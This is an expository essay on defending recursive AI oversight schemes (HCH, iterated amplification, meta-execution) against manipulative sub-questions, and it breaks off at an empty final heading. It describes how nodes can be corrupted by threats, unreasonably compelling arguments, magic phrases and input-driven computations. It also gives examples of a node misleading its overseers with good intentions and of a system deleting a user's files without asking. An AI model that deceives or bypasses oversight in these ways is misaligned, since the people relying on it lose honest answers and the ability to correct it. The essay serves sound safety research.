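# Defending recursive oversight against manipulative sub-questions: isolation, answer filtering and redundancy

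## How recursive oversight works and how a sub-question can corrupt it

Recursive oversight is a family of methods for getting trustworthy answers to questions that are too large for one person to answer or check. A person, or a model that has learned from that person, splits the question into smaller ones and passes them to copies of that person or model, which may split them again. Each copy sends its answer back to the copy that asked, until the first can put together a reply. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. People mostly teach such systems by demonstrating a task or judging the result, and both methods fail when nobody can do the task or tell good work from bad. Splitting the task is a way around this problem, but any copy may read something that turns it against the task, and the copies above it rely on the answer it sends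 back.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the security of a large computer network as an example. No single person can supervise every detail, but a person can break "defend a collection of servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact. Repeated splitting leads to questions a person can answer directly, such as whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious. The approach depends on people being able to break a large task into parts and do the smallest parts themselves.

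### HCH, the idealised tree

The idealised version comes from *Humans Consulting HCH* by paulfchristiano (2018), the username of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. In it, a person has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would. The imitated person has a machine of the same kind, as does the person imitated inside that machine, and so on. Christiano calls this structure HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". He offers it as his best precise model of "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what someone would conclude with all the time he needed, though he calls the model pretty problematic.

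Each copy is a node. A node sees the question it received, any material that came with it, and the answers to the questions it sends out. It works for a limited time, perhaps a few hours, then returns an answer and stops. The method's power comes from the number of nodes. If each node above the bottom level asks ten sub-questions and the tree goes six levels below the first node (the root), the bottom level has a million nodes and the whole tree has 1,111,111. At two hours each, they do about 1,100 working years of one person's thinking, which the root receives as ten short answers.

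HCH is defined as whatever rule for answering questions satisfies the condition "answer as the person would if he could consult this same rule". In a comment under paulfchristiano's post, a reader called cousin_it objected that many rules probably satisfy this condition, some of them weird. Suppose some sentence made everyone who read it repeat it. A tree in which every node answers every question with that sentence would meet the definition. If the tree is finite and every chain of questions ends in a node that answers unaided, only one set of answers is possible, because the answers at the bottom settle those one level up, and so on to the top. But a node in a finite tree would still repeat the sentence if it came across it.

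### Iterated amplification and distillation

Since nobody can run a million copies of a person, iterated amplification tries to approximate the tree by training a model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the fullest early description. In its notation, H is the human expert, X is the model, and Amplifyᴴ(X) is H working with several copies of X. In each round, H receives a question Q and thinks of a sub-question Q₁ that would help. X answers it with A₁. H reads A₁ and asks the next sub-question, and after a fixed number of these H writes the final answer A. X then trains on pairs of Q and A until it can produce the final answer from the question alone. In this last step, called distillation, one fast model learns to reproduce what a slow group does. The improved X becomes H's assistant for the next round.

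At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and X can learn to answer only the questions that H can answer alone. Once X can answer those, H can break slightly harder questions into easy ones, and X learns to answer the harder ones too. H working with X's help always stays slightly more capable than X alone, and X is trained to match that combined performance. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, H′, to predict which sub-questions H would ask and how he would combine the answers, and H′ produces most of the training data. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

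Their experiments were early and small. They used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written algorithm took the place of the human. X learned nearly as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved problems. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The experiments also don't test for manipulation, because the hand-written algorithm follows the same procedure whatever it reads.

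Distillation makes manipulation harder to deal with in one respect. The training pairs record what the group did regardless of the reason, so if a node answered badly because of something it read, X learns to give that bad answer along with the good ones. Christiano and colleagues stress that the finished model need not follow the steps of the tree and may solve the problem in a quite different way. This helps efficiency, but it also means that after training there may be no separate sub-answer to inspect, and the same X assists H in the next round.

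### The bridge review

Christiano and colleagues have in mind questions that come with a mass of material, and mention a hundred-page design document together with the question of what the largest risks in carrying out the design are. H need not read all hundred pages to split that question up. A bridge makes a convenient case. A city asks a tree of reviewers whether a design for a road bridge is safe to build, and part of the tree looks like this:

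- **Root:** Is this bridge design safe to build?
  - **Girders:** Can the main girders carry the heaviest traffic the city expects?
  - **Foundations:** Will the ground under the piers hold?
  - **Steel:** Is the steel as strong as the design assumes?
    - **Design leaf:** What strength do the calculations assume?
    - **Contractor leaf:** What strength do the contractor's test results show?

A leaf is a node that has no sub-questions. The design leaf looks up the calculations and reports that the steel's yield strength, the stress at which it begins to deform permanently, must be at least 355 megapascals. The contractor leaf reads a document from the steel supplier that lists test results for twelve batches. Eleven exceed 355 megapascals and one reaches only 310. If the contractor leaf reports this honestly, the steel node compares the two answers and reports that one batch is too weak.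 The root then reports to the city that the design is safe only if the contractor replaces that batch.

But the contractor's document also contains a passage written to sway whoever reads it, which might be an argument, an appeal or a threat. Suppose it gets the contractor leaf to report that all twelve batches pass. The steel node has no reason to doubt this, because it asked the question to avoid reading the document itself. It finds nothing wrong with the steel, so the root finds nothing wrong with the bridge, and the weak batch goes into the girders even though only one node out of perhaps hundreds behaved badly.

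### How a node turns against its task

A manipulative sub-question is a question or message inside the tree that makes the node reading it stop working honestly on the task. Some writers call these adversarial questions, by analogy with adversarial examples in machine learning, which are inputs that fool a trained model because they differ from what it saw in training. For example, a model trained to spot bone tumours on one hospital's X-ray machine may have learned to rely on the tint of that machine's images. A different tint at another hospital can make the model useless, and someone who knows about the tint can steer its diagnoses. People may be vulnerable in a similar way, because they have only met arguments that other people, with limited time and mostly ordinary motives, happened to think up. A tree that can do a thousand years of thinking may produce arguments well outside that range.

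Political tracts have persuaded large numbers of people to abandon their aims for new and demanding ones, so text can do this to some readers. It is less clear whether it can do this to a careful reviewer. Whoever builds the tree can choose a level-headed person to copy and warn him that some of what he reads may be meant to manipulate him. I expect these precautions would protect him from most propaganda.

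*Threats* are harder to dismiss because they can work on a reader who reasons well. If a node found what looked like sound proof that something terrible would happen unless it gave a certain answer, being intelligent and calm would not obviously help. No one has produced a convincing argument of this kind, which suggests that such arguments are at least uncommon among the messages people have explored. But people have explored only some of the possible messages. Human brains did not evolve to be secure against every string of text, and it would be odd if people had already found the most powerful ones. This last step is an argument from ignorance, though, and it supports the claim that some such text probably exists much better than the claim that a bridge reviewer will probably encounter it.

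A large tree can be likely to contain a corrupted node even when the risk to each node is tiny. If each node in the tree of 1,111,111 has an independent one-in-a-million chance of reading something that corrupts it, the chance that at least one is corrupted is about two in three. The root's answer may still be right, since most single sub-answers make little difference to it and an uncorrupted parent may notice that a reply makes no sense. How much damage one corrupted node can do depends on what it returns to its parent.

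In the mildest case, an answer is simply false, like the contractor leaf's claim about the twelve batches. It can spoil the steel node's answer and whatever depends on that. A worse case is an answer that manipulates the steel node as the original passage manipulated the leaf. The steel node is then corrupted too, and it can write to the root above it and send new questions down to nodes that never saw the contractor's document. Even a short reply can start this, because it only has to get the parent to ask a follow-up, and the next reply can continue the persuasion. The nodes also have a particular reason to trust one another, since each knows that the others are copies of himself, doing what he would do in their place, but he can't see what they have been reading.

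### Where the corruption comes from

In the bridge review, the harmful text came from an outside firm with money at stake. The author may know something about the readers and can revise the text until it works. Any copy of the reviewer that opens the document will read the same text.

A tree can also produce manipulative text of its own. Suppose the foundations node asks for the most convincing case that the ground will hold, and a program under its control generates ten thousand drafts and keeps the one that most impresses a test reader. This is a search for persuasiveness, even if nobody intended harm, and the winning draft may succeed by exploiting a weakness in the reader rather than by being right about the soil. A powerful search for something else, such as hidden flaws in a mathematical model, can similarly turn up a string with an effect that nobody was looking for. A node is unlikely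 to come across an argument that converts it by chance, but a search that selects what the node reads can make this a good deal more likely.

A node can also fail by accident. The contractor leaf might read 310 as 370, have a bad hour, or be a model whose imitation of the reviewer occasionally fails at random. No text caused the error, so a second copy with the same document would probably get it right. After a manipulative passage, a second copy would probably fail in the same way as the first. The two cases can look identical to the steel node, which receives only the words "all twelve batches pass".

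### How likely is this without an adversary?

People who have thought about HCH disagree on whether deliberately harmful text is the main danger. Sceptics point out that adversarial examples in machine learning seldom turn up by chance, because someone has to search for them. They argue that without powerful searches in the tree, brainwashing sentences should stay as rare as they are in ordinary life.

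On this view, we should worry more about *attractors*. An attractor is a set of messages such that a person who receives one of them tends to write another from the same set. Lasting attractors repair themselves, because if a message drifts a little from the pattern, the reader's habits bring the next message back to it. A sequence of flashing lights that somehow made viewers pass it on would be a poor attractor, because one small copying error would destroy it. Better attractors include a very sad letter that makes people write sad letters, a seductive theory, a joke that is too good not to share, or just a way of framing the problem. The self-repairing patterns will mostly look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature.

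In the bridge review, the root might ask each child to list what could go wrong. Each child asks its own children the same question, and the lists get longer at every level, until the root has four hundred hazards and no node has compared a load with a strength. The root advises the city not to build, even though nobody manipulated anybody and every reviewer was conscientious. In a committee, an impatient colleague might have interrupted this, but here all the reviewers are copies of the same person. Asking more copies would not help much, since they share the habit of listing hazards.

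I find this persuasive if no adversary can get text into the tree. An adversary who can, whether a person or another AI system, could run exactly the kind of inhuman search that the tree avoids, looking for a message that seems innocent but leads a node working on it to write a question that corrupts another node. The tree's own avoidance of such searches doesn't protect it from this. Assuming that no such adversary can reach the tree may be reasonable for an isolated group of researchers working on mathematics. That assumption fails for the bridge, and I think for most work anyone would pay for, because reviewing a design means reading documents by people who want it approved. The attractor argument is still a reason to worry about failures that could happen without an adversary. None of this rests on measurement, and nobody in the exchange could say how common either kind of failure would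 be.

### When the tree misleads people with good intentions

A different objection is that one form of the problem exists before any node has read anything. HCH does what the person would do with the tree's resources, which may not be to answer the question. Suppose the root learns during the review that the old bridge next to the site is about to collapse, and that the city will close it only if the new design gets approval this week. A decent reviewer might leave out the weak batch of steel and sort it out later. He would be misleading the city because he cares about the people driving over the old bridge, not because his values had changed or a text had corrupted him, and a perfect imitation of him would do the same.

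One response is that people would first use such a tree as an obedient research assistant, which works on whatever they ask even when the question is a poor one, and leave more ambitious uses for later. But the case for trusting the tree was that it imitates a human. If it is to stay on task where that human would not, it has to stop imitating him at that point, and trusting it then requires another reason. A rule that only on-topic answers may leave the tree does not provide one, because it limits how the reviewer can act on his motives without changing them. It may help that the H of a real system would more likely be a group of researchers with software, written procedures and colleagues to consult than one man alone. Such a group might be both steadier and more willing to stay within its brief.

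I don't think this objection has a full answer, and it limits what any repair to the tree can achieve. Defences against manipulative sub-questions check for nodes that behave differently from how the chosen person normally would. If he would normally distort the truth slightly in some situation, a second copy of him checking the first won't see anything wrong.

All three defences can be applied to the contractor's passage. Isolation limits what each node sees. The leaf might receive only the table of test results without the surrounding prose or, in the strict form that Christiano calls meta-execution, no node would read the whole document. Answer filtering puts a check between the contractor leaf and the steel node. The check could, for instance, pass on twelve numbers and block any reply that contains advice. Redundancy gives the contractor's document to several leaves and compares their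 answers, which will catch the leaf that misread 310 but may not catch a passage that sways all of them.

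## Isolation: the argument that small questions are safer

Giving the contractor leaf only the table of test results would protect it from the passage around the table. But someone first has to extract the table from the document, which seems to require reading the passage. Meta-execution, which Christiano worked out in 2016, is his method for avoiding this problem.

### How a tree can use a sentence that no node reads

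Nodes in meta-execution communicate by messages. A message is a short text that may contain references, written here in square brackets, to other messages or nodes. A node that receives "Is [x] larger than [y]?" can read the words but not the contents of the two references until it opens them. It has four options: open a reference, start a new node, send a message to a node and read the reply, or finish by writing its own reply. A node can include a reference in a message without ever opening it.

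Suppose the tree receives the sentence "Anna is not playing solitaire" and has to work out what it means. The steps might go like this:

1. The first node receives "the string with list of characters [x]". It leaves [x] closed and asks other nodes to find the gaps between words, each of them looking at a single character.
2. It now has "the sentence with list of words [x]". Behind [x] are five nodes, each of which has read one word and can answer questions about it.
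3. A node that works on grammar questions these five without asking what their words are. It learns that the first word is a name, that the third reverses the meaning of what follows, that the fourth is a verb, and so on.
4. From the replies it builds a new message, "the assertion that [x] satisfies property [y]", where [x] now stands for Anna. Behind [y] is "does not satisfy the property [z]", behind [z] is "is currently performing action [w]", and behind [w] are the nodes that read the last two words.

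If asked whether the sentence is a denial, a node can answer from the messages behind [y] and [z], without knowing who Anna is or what she isn't doing. The tree also writes its output by asking small questions. One node asks what the first character of the answer should be, another asks about the rest, and nodes can narrow each of these questions until the only valid replies are "yes" and "no". If a reply is neither, the node asks again.

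Two other rules limit the damage a corrupted node can do. First, answering a question creates a second version of the node that includes the exchange, and leaves the original unchanged. If a text corrupts the second version, other nodes can still consult the original. Second, each node has a limited budget of operations. The root might start with a billion, each look or message uses one, and a node that asks a question must give part of its own budget to the node that answers. A corrupted node can therefore waste only what its parent gave it.

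### What the small pieces are for

Christiano calls the aim security amplification, which means combining nodes into a group for which a harmful input is harder to find than for any one of them. He measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input on which the system fails to do even roughly what people want. This difficulty has to multiply from round to round. If each round doubles the work of finding a harmful input, ten rounds make it about a thousand times harder, whereas adding the original amount of work each round makes it only eleven times harder.

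The rounds alternate with distillation, which trains a new model on the answers of a group of models. The group should have fewer weaknesses than the person its models imitate, and the new model should inherit only the weaknesses that remain. The models need not become more capable along the way. The person must be fairly hard to exploit at the start, because if ordinary questions often made him fail, the group would have few reliable answers to work from. The procedure also does not remove weaknesses that come from the training itself.

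Small pieces should help because an attacker no longer writes what most nodes read. The attacker writes the input, but higher nodes choose how to describe it to lower ones, and they try to avoid descriptions that might cause trouble. Only nodes that open a raw piece of the input read the attacker's own words, and they read very few. To see whether this makes an attack much harder, Christiano considered three kinds of weakness, looking for one that would be about as easy to exploit after a round of security amplification as before it.

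### A magic phrase

The first kind is a node that fails badly whenever its input contains the words "not playing solitaire". Neither the node nor the tree's builders know this. A defence has to work even if nobody discovers the phrase, partly because the attacker may be cleverer than the defenders and partly because an early, weak group cannot search for all its own weaknesses.

In the example above, no node sees all three words together. This matters even more if merely thinking of the phrase is enough to cause the failure. In that case, showing a reader one letter at a time would not protect him, because after "not playing so" he might guess the rest. The node that reads "solitaire" has no such clue, because it isn't shown the words that came before.

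The tree still has to write about what it has understood, so an attacker could devise a situation in which the phrase is the obvious thing to write. Christiano proposes that nodes choose their wording partly at random. If a node picks each of three words at random from ten equally good options, it produces a given combination one time in a thousand. The attacker then has to engineer a situation that makes the phrase likely despite this randomness, which is probably much harder than typing it. A tree with a million nodes will still sometimes produce the phrase by chance, and Christiano relies on redundancy to handle these failures.

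Random wording doesn't help if a node fails on a common phrase such as "one more", because the node will soon encounter it anyway. Christiano would consider such a node too insecure to start with. Some tasks also leave little room to vary the wording, such as when a user wants an exact quotation. The tree can limit the extra work by breaking up a thousand-word message in stages. One round can break the message into sentences, and later rounds can make the handling of sentences safer by breaking them into words.

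### An unreasonably compelling argument

Some arguments might convince people whether or not their conclusions are true. Handling single words carefully doesn't protect against such arguments, because the tree has to evaluate them at some point. That evaluation would also have to be split into small questions, such as "Does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?"

A node can check some arguments without knowing what they are about. If [a] is the claim that everything in [p] has the property [q], and [b] is the claim that [m] is in [p], then a node can confirm that [m] has [q] without knowing what [m], [p] and [q] refer to. But few persuasive arguments are syllogisms. Most depend on analogies, on weighing evidence or on a sense of what is plausible, and it is unclear how anyone could judge these without looking at their subject matter. Christiano thought people could find procedures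 at least slightly more abstract than consulting their intuition about the whole argument, and that experiments could settle whether these worked. He considered it much more likely that isolation would fail because nodes had to read arguments directly than that abstract evaluation would work but still be insecure.

Christiano uses a test for when an argument is *unreasonably* convincing. If a reliable source tells you that you will hear an argument, judge it correctly and come to believe X, you may as well believe X now. So if you saw a full account of how an argument had persuaded you, and did not think it should have, your evaluation went wrong somewhere. Meta-execution produces accounts like this, with entries such as "I concluded that [x] followed from [a] and [b]".

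When a bad argument survives this review, a node may have answered "yes" to a single step because that step was misleadingly persuasive. Another round can break the step into smaller ones. Or the steps may be as described, and the reviewer may be wrong to approve of the sequence. More seriously, an attacker might find an argument that convinces the node, whose abstract summary convinces the node that it was right to be convinced, and so on for summaries of summaries. Christiano calls this a fixed point. If one exists, adding rounds cannot make attacking the tree harder than finding that argument.

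He could not think of a plausible example that was plainly wrong, and suspected that an argument that passes every such review convinces people for reasons they would endorse. A possible counterexample is a doctrine that treats every doubt as a symptom of the error it claims to cure, since its defenders can readily answer both a reader's first objection and his worry about that answer. But a careful reviewer would probably reject the doctrine immediately if he saw it in abstract form, as "[x] counts every objection to [x] as evidence for [x]". Abstraction would help less with a mistaken principle that the reviewer sincerely holds, since he would apply the same principle at every level of review. Passing all the reviews shows that an argument agrees with one person's considered standards, but not that it is right.

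### An appeal to a broken intuition

Some questions can't be split any further because a person answers them in twenty seconds and can't explain how. Most of these answers may be sound, but a few may be wildly wrong. In Christiano's example, someone considers a thought experiment about simulations and torture, panics, and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could make the whole decision depend on one such reaction.

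The surrounding nodes can still handle the reaction carefully. They can randomly reword the question many times, so that a quirk of one wording matters less. They can also examine the question's structure for reasons intuition might be unreliable, and compare the answers with those to similar questions. Most importantly, they can treat the reaction as one piece of evidence. If a scenario leads a node to answer that some action is extraordinarily important, that is a strong reason to investigate the action but not a reason to take it.

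This works well if the node fails by reporting honestly but mistakenly. It works less well if the scenario turns the node against its task, because a node trying to mislead can describe its reaction however it likes. Varying the details also does nothing about a fault in the core of the intuition, because every version shares that core. Christiano responds, much as he does with the fixed point, that if an intuition survives all these tests, it is no longer clear why it should be called a weakness. That is a fair point about the word "weakness", but it gives little reassurance to anyone who has to act on the answer.

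Christiano said people could test much of this by acting as the nodes themselves. They could choose a simple idea and see whether a group working by meta-execution can make sensible decisions without any member encountering that idea, even when an opponent writes the inputs. He had spent part of a summer experimenting with the method in a programming project and came away more optimistic about it, though he expected it to be hard to tell whether a working version made anything more secure. In a later note, he still thought the general approach plausible but said meta-execution would not be enough on its own.

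### Measuring how simple a question is

By 2018 Christiano had turned the intuition behind these examples into a quantitative argument. Suppose every question has a complexity k. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest question that corrupts a single node, and k⁰ the complexity of the simplest questions the tree needs, which it cannot break down any further. The hope is that kᴬ is greater than k⁰. If so, the tree can split any harmful question into parts that all have complexity below kᴬ and are therefore safe. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on one node, and building groups out of groups should increase the minimum complexity of an attack again.

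Complexity here has a particular meaning. Imagine Christiano picking questions at random, by any method short of trying to do harm. He might type random letters, think of something in his own life, or divide up the space of possible questions and toss a coin at each fork. Let µ(Q) be the probability that he picks the question Q. Then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A question that turns up once in 1,024 random picks has a complexity of 10 bits, and each further bit halves its probability. Someone picking questions at random would therefore expect to try about a thousand before hitting a given 10-bit question, and about 10¹⁸ before hitting a given 60-bit one. Complexity depends on how likely people are to ask a question rather than on its length, so a long question that people often ask can be simple in this sense.

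One of Christiano's methods for picking questions makes the argument work. Half the time he first picks a parent question at random, imagines the tree answering it, and takes one of the resulting sub-questions. Suppose each parent leads to N sub-questions, and that the sub-question Q′ can arise from any of the parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on. To reach Q′ through one particular parent Qi, he must

- use this method, which has probability 1/2,
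- pick Qi as the parent, which has probability µ(Qi), and
- choose Q′ from its N sub-questions, which has probability 1/N.

Multiplying these and adding up over all the parents gives µ(Qi)/2N for each, and he may also reach Q′ by some other method, so

µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qi)/2N.

The sub-question Q′ is simpler than its parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this as long as Q accounts for no more than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the parents. In other words, somebody who sees only the sub-question must have at most a 1/(2N) chance of guessing which parent it came from. With N = 16, that limit is 1 in 32, or 2⁻⁵, so the sub-question must discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

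Suppose 1,000 parent questions, each with a complexity of 60 bits, lead to the same sub-question, and N is 16. Together the parents have a probability of 1,000 × 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 2⁻⁵⁰. Dividing by 32 gives about 2⁻⁵⁵, so the sub-question has a complexity of at most about 55 bits. With only 32 such parents, the bound is 60 bits, the same as each parent's complexity, so splitting has gained nothing. With a single parent, the bound is 65 bits, so the sub-question might be more complex than its parent.

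References let many parents share a sub-question. "When did [a] happen?" could come from "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" or many other questions. If the node writes out the event's name and the reason for asking, a reader can guess the parent and the advantage is lost.

An attacker will look for a parent whose sub-questions are unique to it. Randomizing the wording helps here too, and the same measure shows by how much. If a node draws question Q with probability η(Q), Christiano defines the complexity of the draw as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)). A node that always sends the same 60-bit question has a complexity of 60 bits. If it chooses evenly among 1,024 different 60-bit questions, the complexity falls to 50 bits, because an attacker who wants one exact wording will get it on average only once in 1,024 attempts.

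Christiano did not believe this was the right definition of complexity and expected to find a better one. He thought a good version would need a way of splitting questions in which every small set of questions links mostly to questions outside the set, a property called small-set expansion. Otherwise an attacker might find a handful of strange questions that mainly lead to one another. His definition is also partly circular. Half of µ comes from how often questions appear in the tree itself, so frequent questions count as simple. The algebra does not show that these questions are harmless, so that part of the argument depends on evidence about people.

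### How many possible inputs are safe?

Christiano felt fairly safe in guessing that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack on a thoughtful AI researcher who had been briefed on every danger anyone could think of. He felt unsafe guessing the same for 10³⁰ questions (about 100 bits), and he did not know where in between attacks would begin to appear.

People could check the lower number, 10⁸. One person writing a test question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need fifty years to write 10⁸. But Christiano thought that testers who looked for likely attacks would find them between ten and a thousand times as often as testers who chose questions at random. A team of ten might then do the equivalent of 10⁸ random questions in somewhere between a few weeks and five years. If they found an attack, they could try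 to strengthen the overseer against it, though Christiano said he would be surprised if they found one against a careful overseer. Checking 10³⁰ questions would take the same team more than 10²⁰ years, even with the thousandfold speed-up.

A search that finds nothing still leaves some doubt. If 10⁸ random questions contain no attack, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that attacks make up less than about 3 in 10⁸ of the questions µ produces. A tree that asks billions of questions could still encounter one. To rule this out, its builders would have to fix in advance the list of inputs that a node may receive, and then check the whole list.

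William Saunders, an alignment researcher who studied Christiano's scheme, used the name low-bandwidth overseer for someone who works under such a rule. This overseer may read only messages from a limited, finite set, which covers the original question as well as the replies to his sub-questions. He can pass other material along by reference but may not look at it. A high-bandwidth overseer, by contrast, can spend anything from fifteen minutes to a day reading whatever he likes. Saunders concluded that Christiano's argument for security applies only to the low-bandwidth kind, and he worked out what input sets of the two sizes would amount to:

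| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Typical English allows longer messages because much of it is predictable. The bridge question "What strength do the contractor's test results show?" has eight words and might fit within the lower limit, but the answer would exceed even the upper limit. Twelve three-digit numbers have 10³⁶ possible values, so the node would have to handle the batches one or two at a time.

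Splitting questions this finely requires a very large tree. If every split removed 5 bits, as in the example with 1,000 parents, a 60-bit question would need seven splits to fall below 27 bits. With sixteen sub-questions at each split, the bottom level would have 268 million nodes.

Saunders also noted that a person who can receive only finitely many possible messages could in principle be replaced by a table of their answers. Anyone who doubts that a task could be done by looking up answers in such a table a vast number of times should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. Christiano accepted that these overseers would lose some ordinary skills, such as translating a sentence by reading it, but hoped that enough of them together could make up for the loss by reasoning.

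### Why a group of cooperative nodes may not cooperate

Making every small question safe protects only the individual nodes. Christiano calls a node corrigible if it is honest and cooperative towards the user and open to the user's corrections, but a group of corrigible nodes is not necessarily corrigible as a whole.

Suppose a user asks a tree to tidy up his computer. A node asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of his values. It then asks "What action is best according to those values?" Both questions look harmless and every node answers honestly, but the description is a guess. If it gives a 70 per cent chance that the user wants his old files gone, the highest-scoring action may be to delete them. Worse, a plan chosen purely to satisfy the description need not give the user a chance to object.

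The node could instead ask, "If this is our best guess about the user's values, what should we do?" A sensible answer is to ask the user before deleting anything, because the question allows for the guess being wrong. Christiano thought it feasible, though not certain, that a whole tree could work this way, but it would probably need more nodes to reach the same performance. Good sense alone would not be enough for the person being copied, who would have to know which ways of dividing up a task produce a plan that resists correction. Christiano regarded that as an unsolved theoretical problem.

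A second danger comes from attractors. Over a long computation, some of the patterns that spread best might start to behave as though they had aims of their own. Christiano hoped to control this by applying security amplification to whole groups as well as single nodes, but said the tools for analysing it were missing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that well-behaved parts do not guarantee a well-behaved whole. Christiano replied that he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". In his view, a system goes wrong because something in it optimises for the wrong result, so he proposed to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without adding one, and repeat. This answers the charge that he had assumed the whole would resemble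 its parts, but the safety of the tree then depends on combining nodes without introducing harmful optimisation. The example of the user's deleted files shows how easily one innocent-looking pair of questions can introduce it.

Low-bandwidth overseers have an advantage here. Because the list of possible messages is finite, a team of specialists could decide in advance how a node should respond to each one, or at least write a manual for responding. They could also study each way of splitting a question before the tree used it. Saunders argued against picturing the nodes as casual workers who answer whatever comes in, because that leaves out the care that could go into the design.

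The team would still have to foresee what its rules do in combination. Meta-execution is Turing-complete, meaning that with enough time and memory it can carry out any computation a computer can. One reference can hold the data and another the current position in it, while nodes answer small questions about the next step. This becomes dangerous if the input can determine which computation the tree performs. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of software and other systems that turned out to have this power by accident, describes how attackers build a working computer out of a system's existing parts and use it against the rest of the system. In return-oriented programming, for example, the attacker strings together fragments of the existing program without adding any code.

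The equivalent in a tree would be an input that leads honest nodes, one harmless step at a time, to carry out a procedure the attacker designed. Each node might see only "Which of [a] and [b] comes next?" and answer correctly. Isolation doesn't protect against this, because no node has to read anything harmful. It may even make the attack harder to notice, since a reader who saw the whole input might recognize it as a program.

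## What isolation costs in knowledge and judgement

Someone who speaks English and French well can translate an English sentence into French, but he usually can't say how he chose the words. He learned from thousands of examples, and he can use what he learned only by reading a sentence and noticing what comes to mind. Now suppose each node in a tree is a copy of this translator but sees only one word, which isn't the kind of input he translates well. The copy that reads "bank" knows that it can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money, but he can't tell which, because "muddy" went to another node. Other copies can ask whether the sentence mentions water, but only if one of them realises that this is worth asking.

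Christiano credits this example to Wei Dai, a cryptographer and frequent critic of his proposals. Christiano's answer was to split such tasks anyway and accept that translation would get worse with each round of amplification. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. In effect, what Christiano calls an "impoverished overseer" would replace the original person and could answer only the billion most common questions.

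The tree would then have to recover the lost skill from outside sources, such as dictionaries, translated books or human translators. Christiano did not see this as a special defect, since nobody expected the tree to know facts about the world without looking them up. It would need a good policy for finding and using information, and training could compress the results into the model. But using a translator exposes the tree to whatever the translator writes, so it must weigh the benefit against the risk. Christiano conceded that the security problem remains, though this approach might separate it from the problem of training the model.

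### Translating by small questions

Christiano also sketched how a tree could translate without an expert reading the sentence. It would first work out the meaning and then express that meaning in the other language. Wei Dai supplied a test sentence about some undisciplined children in a class, who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". The first half of the job might go like this:

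1. A node receives "the sentence with list of words [x]" and considers every way of cutting the list in two.
2. For each cut, it asks other nodes what the two parts might mean and how plausible each meaning is.
3. For each pair of meanings, it asks what the parts could mean together.
4. It compares the results from all the cuts and keeps the most plausible.

One cut falls just before "couldn't". Nodes might judge the meanings on either side of it by asking whether a phrase is an idiom, how often similar constructions appear in a large database, or what would follow if the sentence were true.

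The sentence has twenty words and nineteen possible cuts. If nodes cut every part again in every possible way, down to single words, and never reuse an answer, they ask about 1.2 billion (3¹⁹) questions about meaning. Most are repeats, since the sentence contains only 210 different stretches of consecutive words. Distillation also reduces the work, because a model that has learned to interpret short phrases can answer questions about them directly.

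This only works if a model can learn each intermediate step. Wei Dai pointed out that by 2018 machine learning could translate well after training on pairs of sentences, but could not apply linguistics well enough to translate that way. The tree might therefore need a harder skill to reach one that is fairly easy to learn directly. Similarly, a neural network might predict some property of a molecule from past measurements, but if an overseer splits the task as a physicist would, the nodes end up having to simulate quantum mechanics.

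Christiano accepted that this was a general restriction on iterated amplification, but replied that the tree need not do the physics. It could look for the same pattern in the measurements that the neural network relies on. But someone would then have to show that it was safe to use a rule that works for reasons nobody understands.

Correcting mistakes is also harder. If a customer sends back a bad translation, ordinary training slightly adjusts all the network's weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. In a tree, the mistake might come from any one of many small answers, each sensible given what its node saw. Saunders suggested starting from the corrected translation and working down, asking at each node which sub-answer would have to change. Christiano instead expected to add the correction to a store of past experience that nodes consult when making decisions. But if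 no node has the linguistic concept that would explain the error, it is unclear how either method would supply it.

### Can weak overseers still solve anything?

The impoverished overseer is *universal* if enough copies of him, suitably organised, can become arbitrarily capable. If he isn't, adding copies stops helping at some level of difficulty. The group can be universal without knowing everything the original person knew. Christiano's test was to imagine that the person had never learned the skill in question. Someone who knows no French can still reason about bridges, and can learn French if he needs to, so losing French alone should not stop the group from being universal.

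Isolation might do harm by preventing any one node from thinking about a large subject all at once. A critic of the scheme imagined a scientist who needs a week to absorb what his predecessors have found and disappears at the end of it. His replacement spends the next week doing the same, and nobody makes any progress. Christiano thought the group could hold the knowledge collectively. One node might work with "the theory that reality is the only thing satisfying both [a] and [b]", while other nodes understand [a] and [b]. Yudkowsky had suggested that calculus might be hard to divide up this way. Christiano replied that a group can divide up anything people can write down formally, and that intuition mainly helps people reach the same conclusions faster.

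This answer works well for textbook calculus, but less well for calculus before it was formalised, when mathematicians used ideas they could not properly define. Christiano replied that in such cases a tree can replace a flash of insight with a search through possible solutions, provided it can safely evaluate what the search finds. That condition is hard to meet, because a search through many candidates may also find one that fools the evaluator.

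If weak overseers are universal, their answers to simple questions form a small core from which a large enough tree could build any kind of reasoning. Christiano thought finding such a core would require a better understanding of intelligence. He thought that amplification, if it worked, was equally likely to use an explicit core that people understood or a messy one learned from human answers.

### Understanding what a person wants

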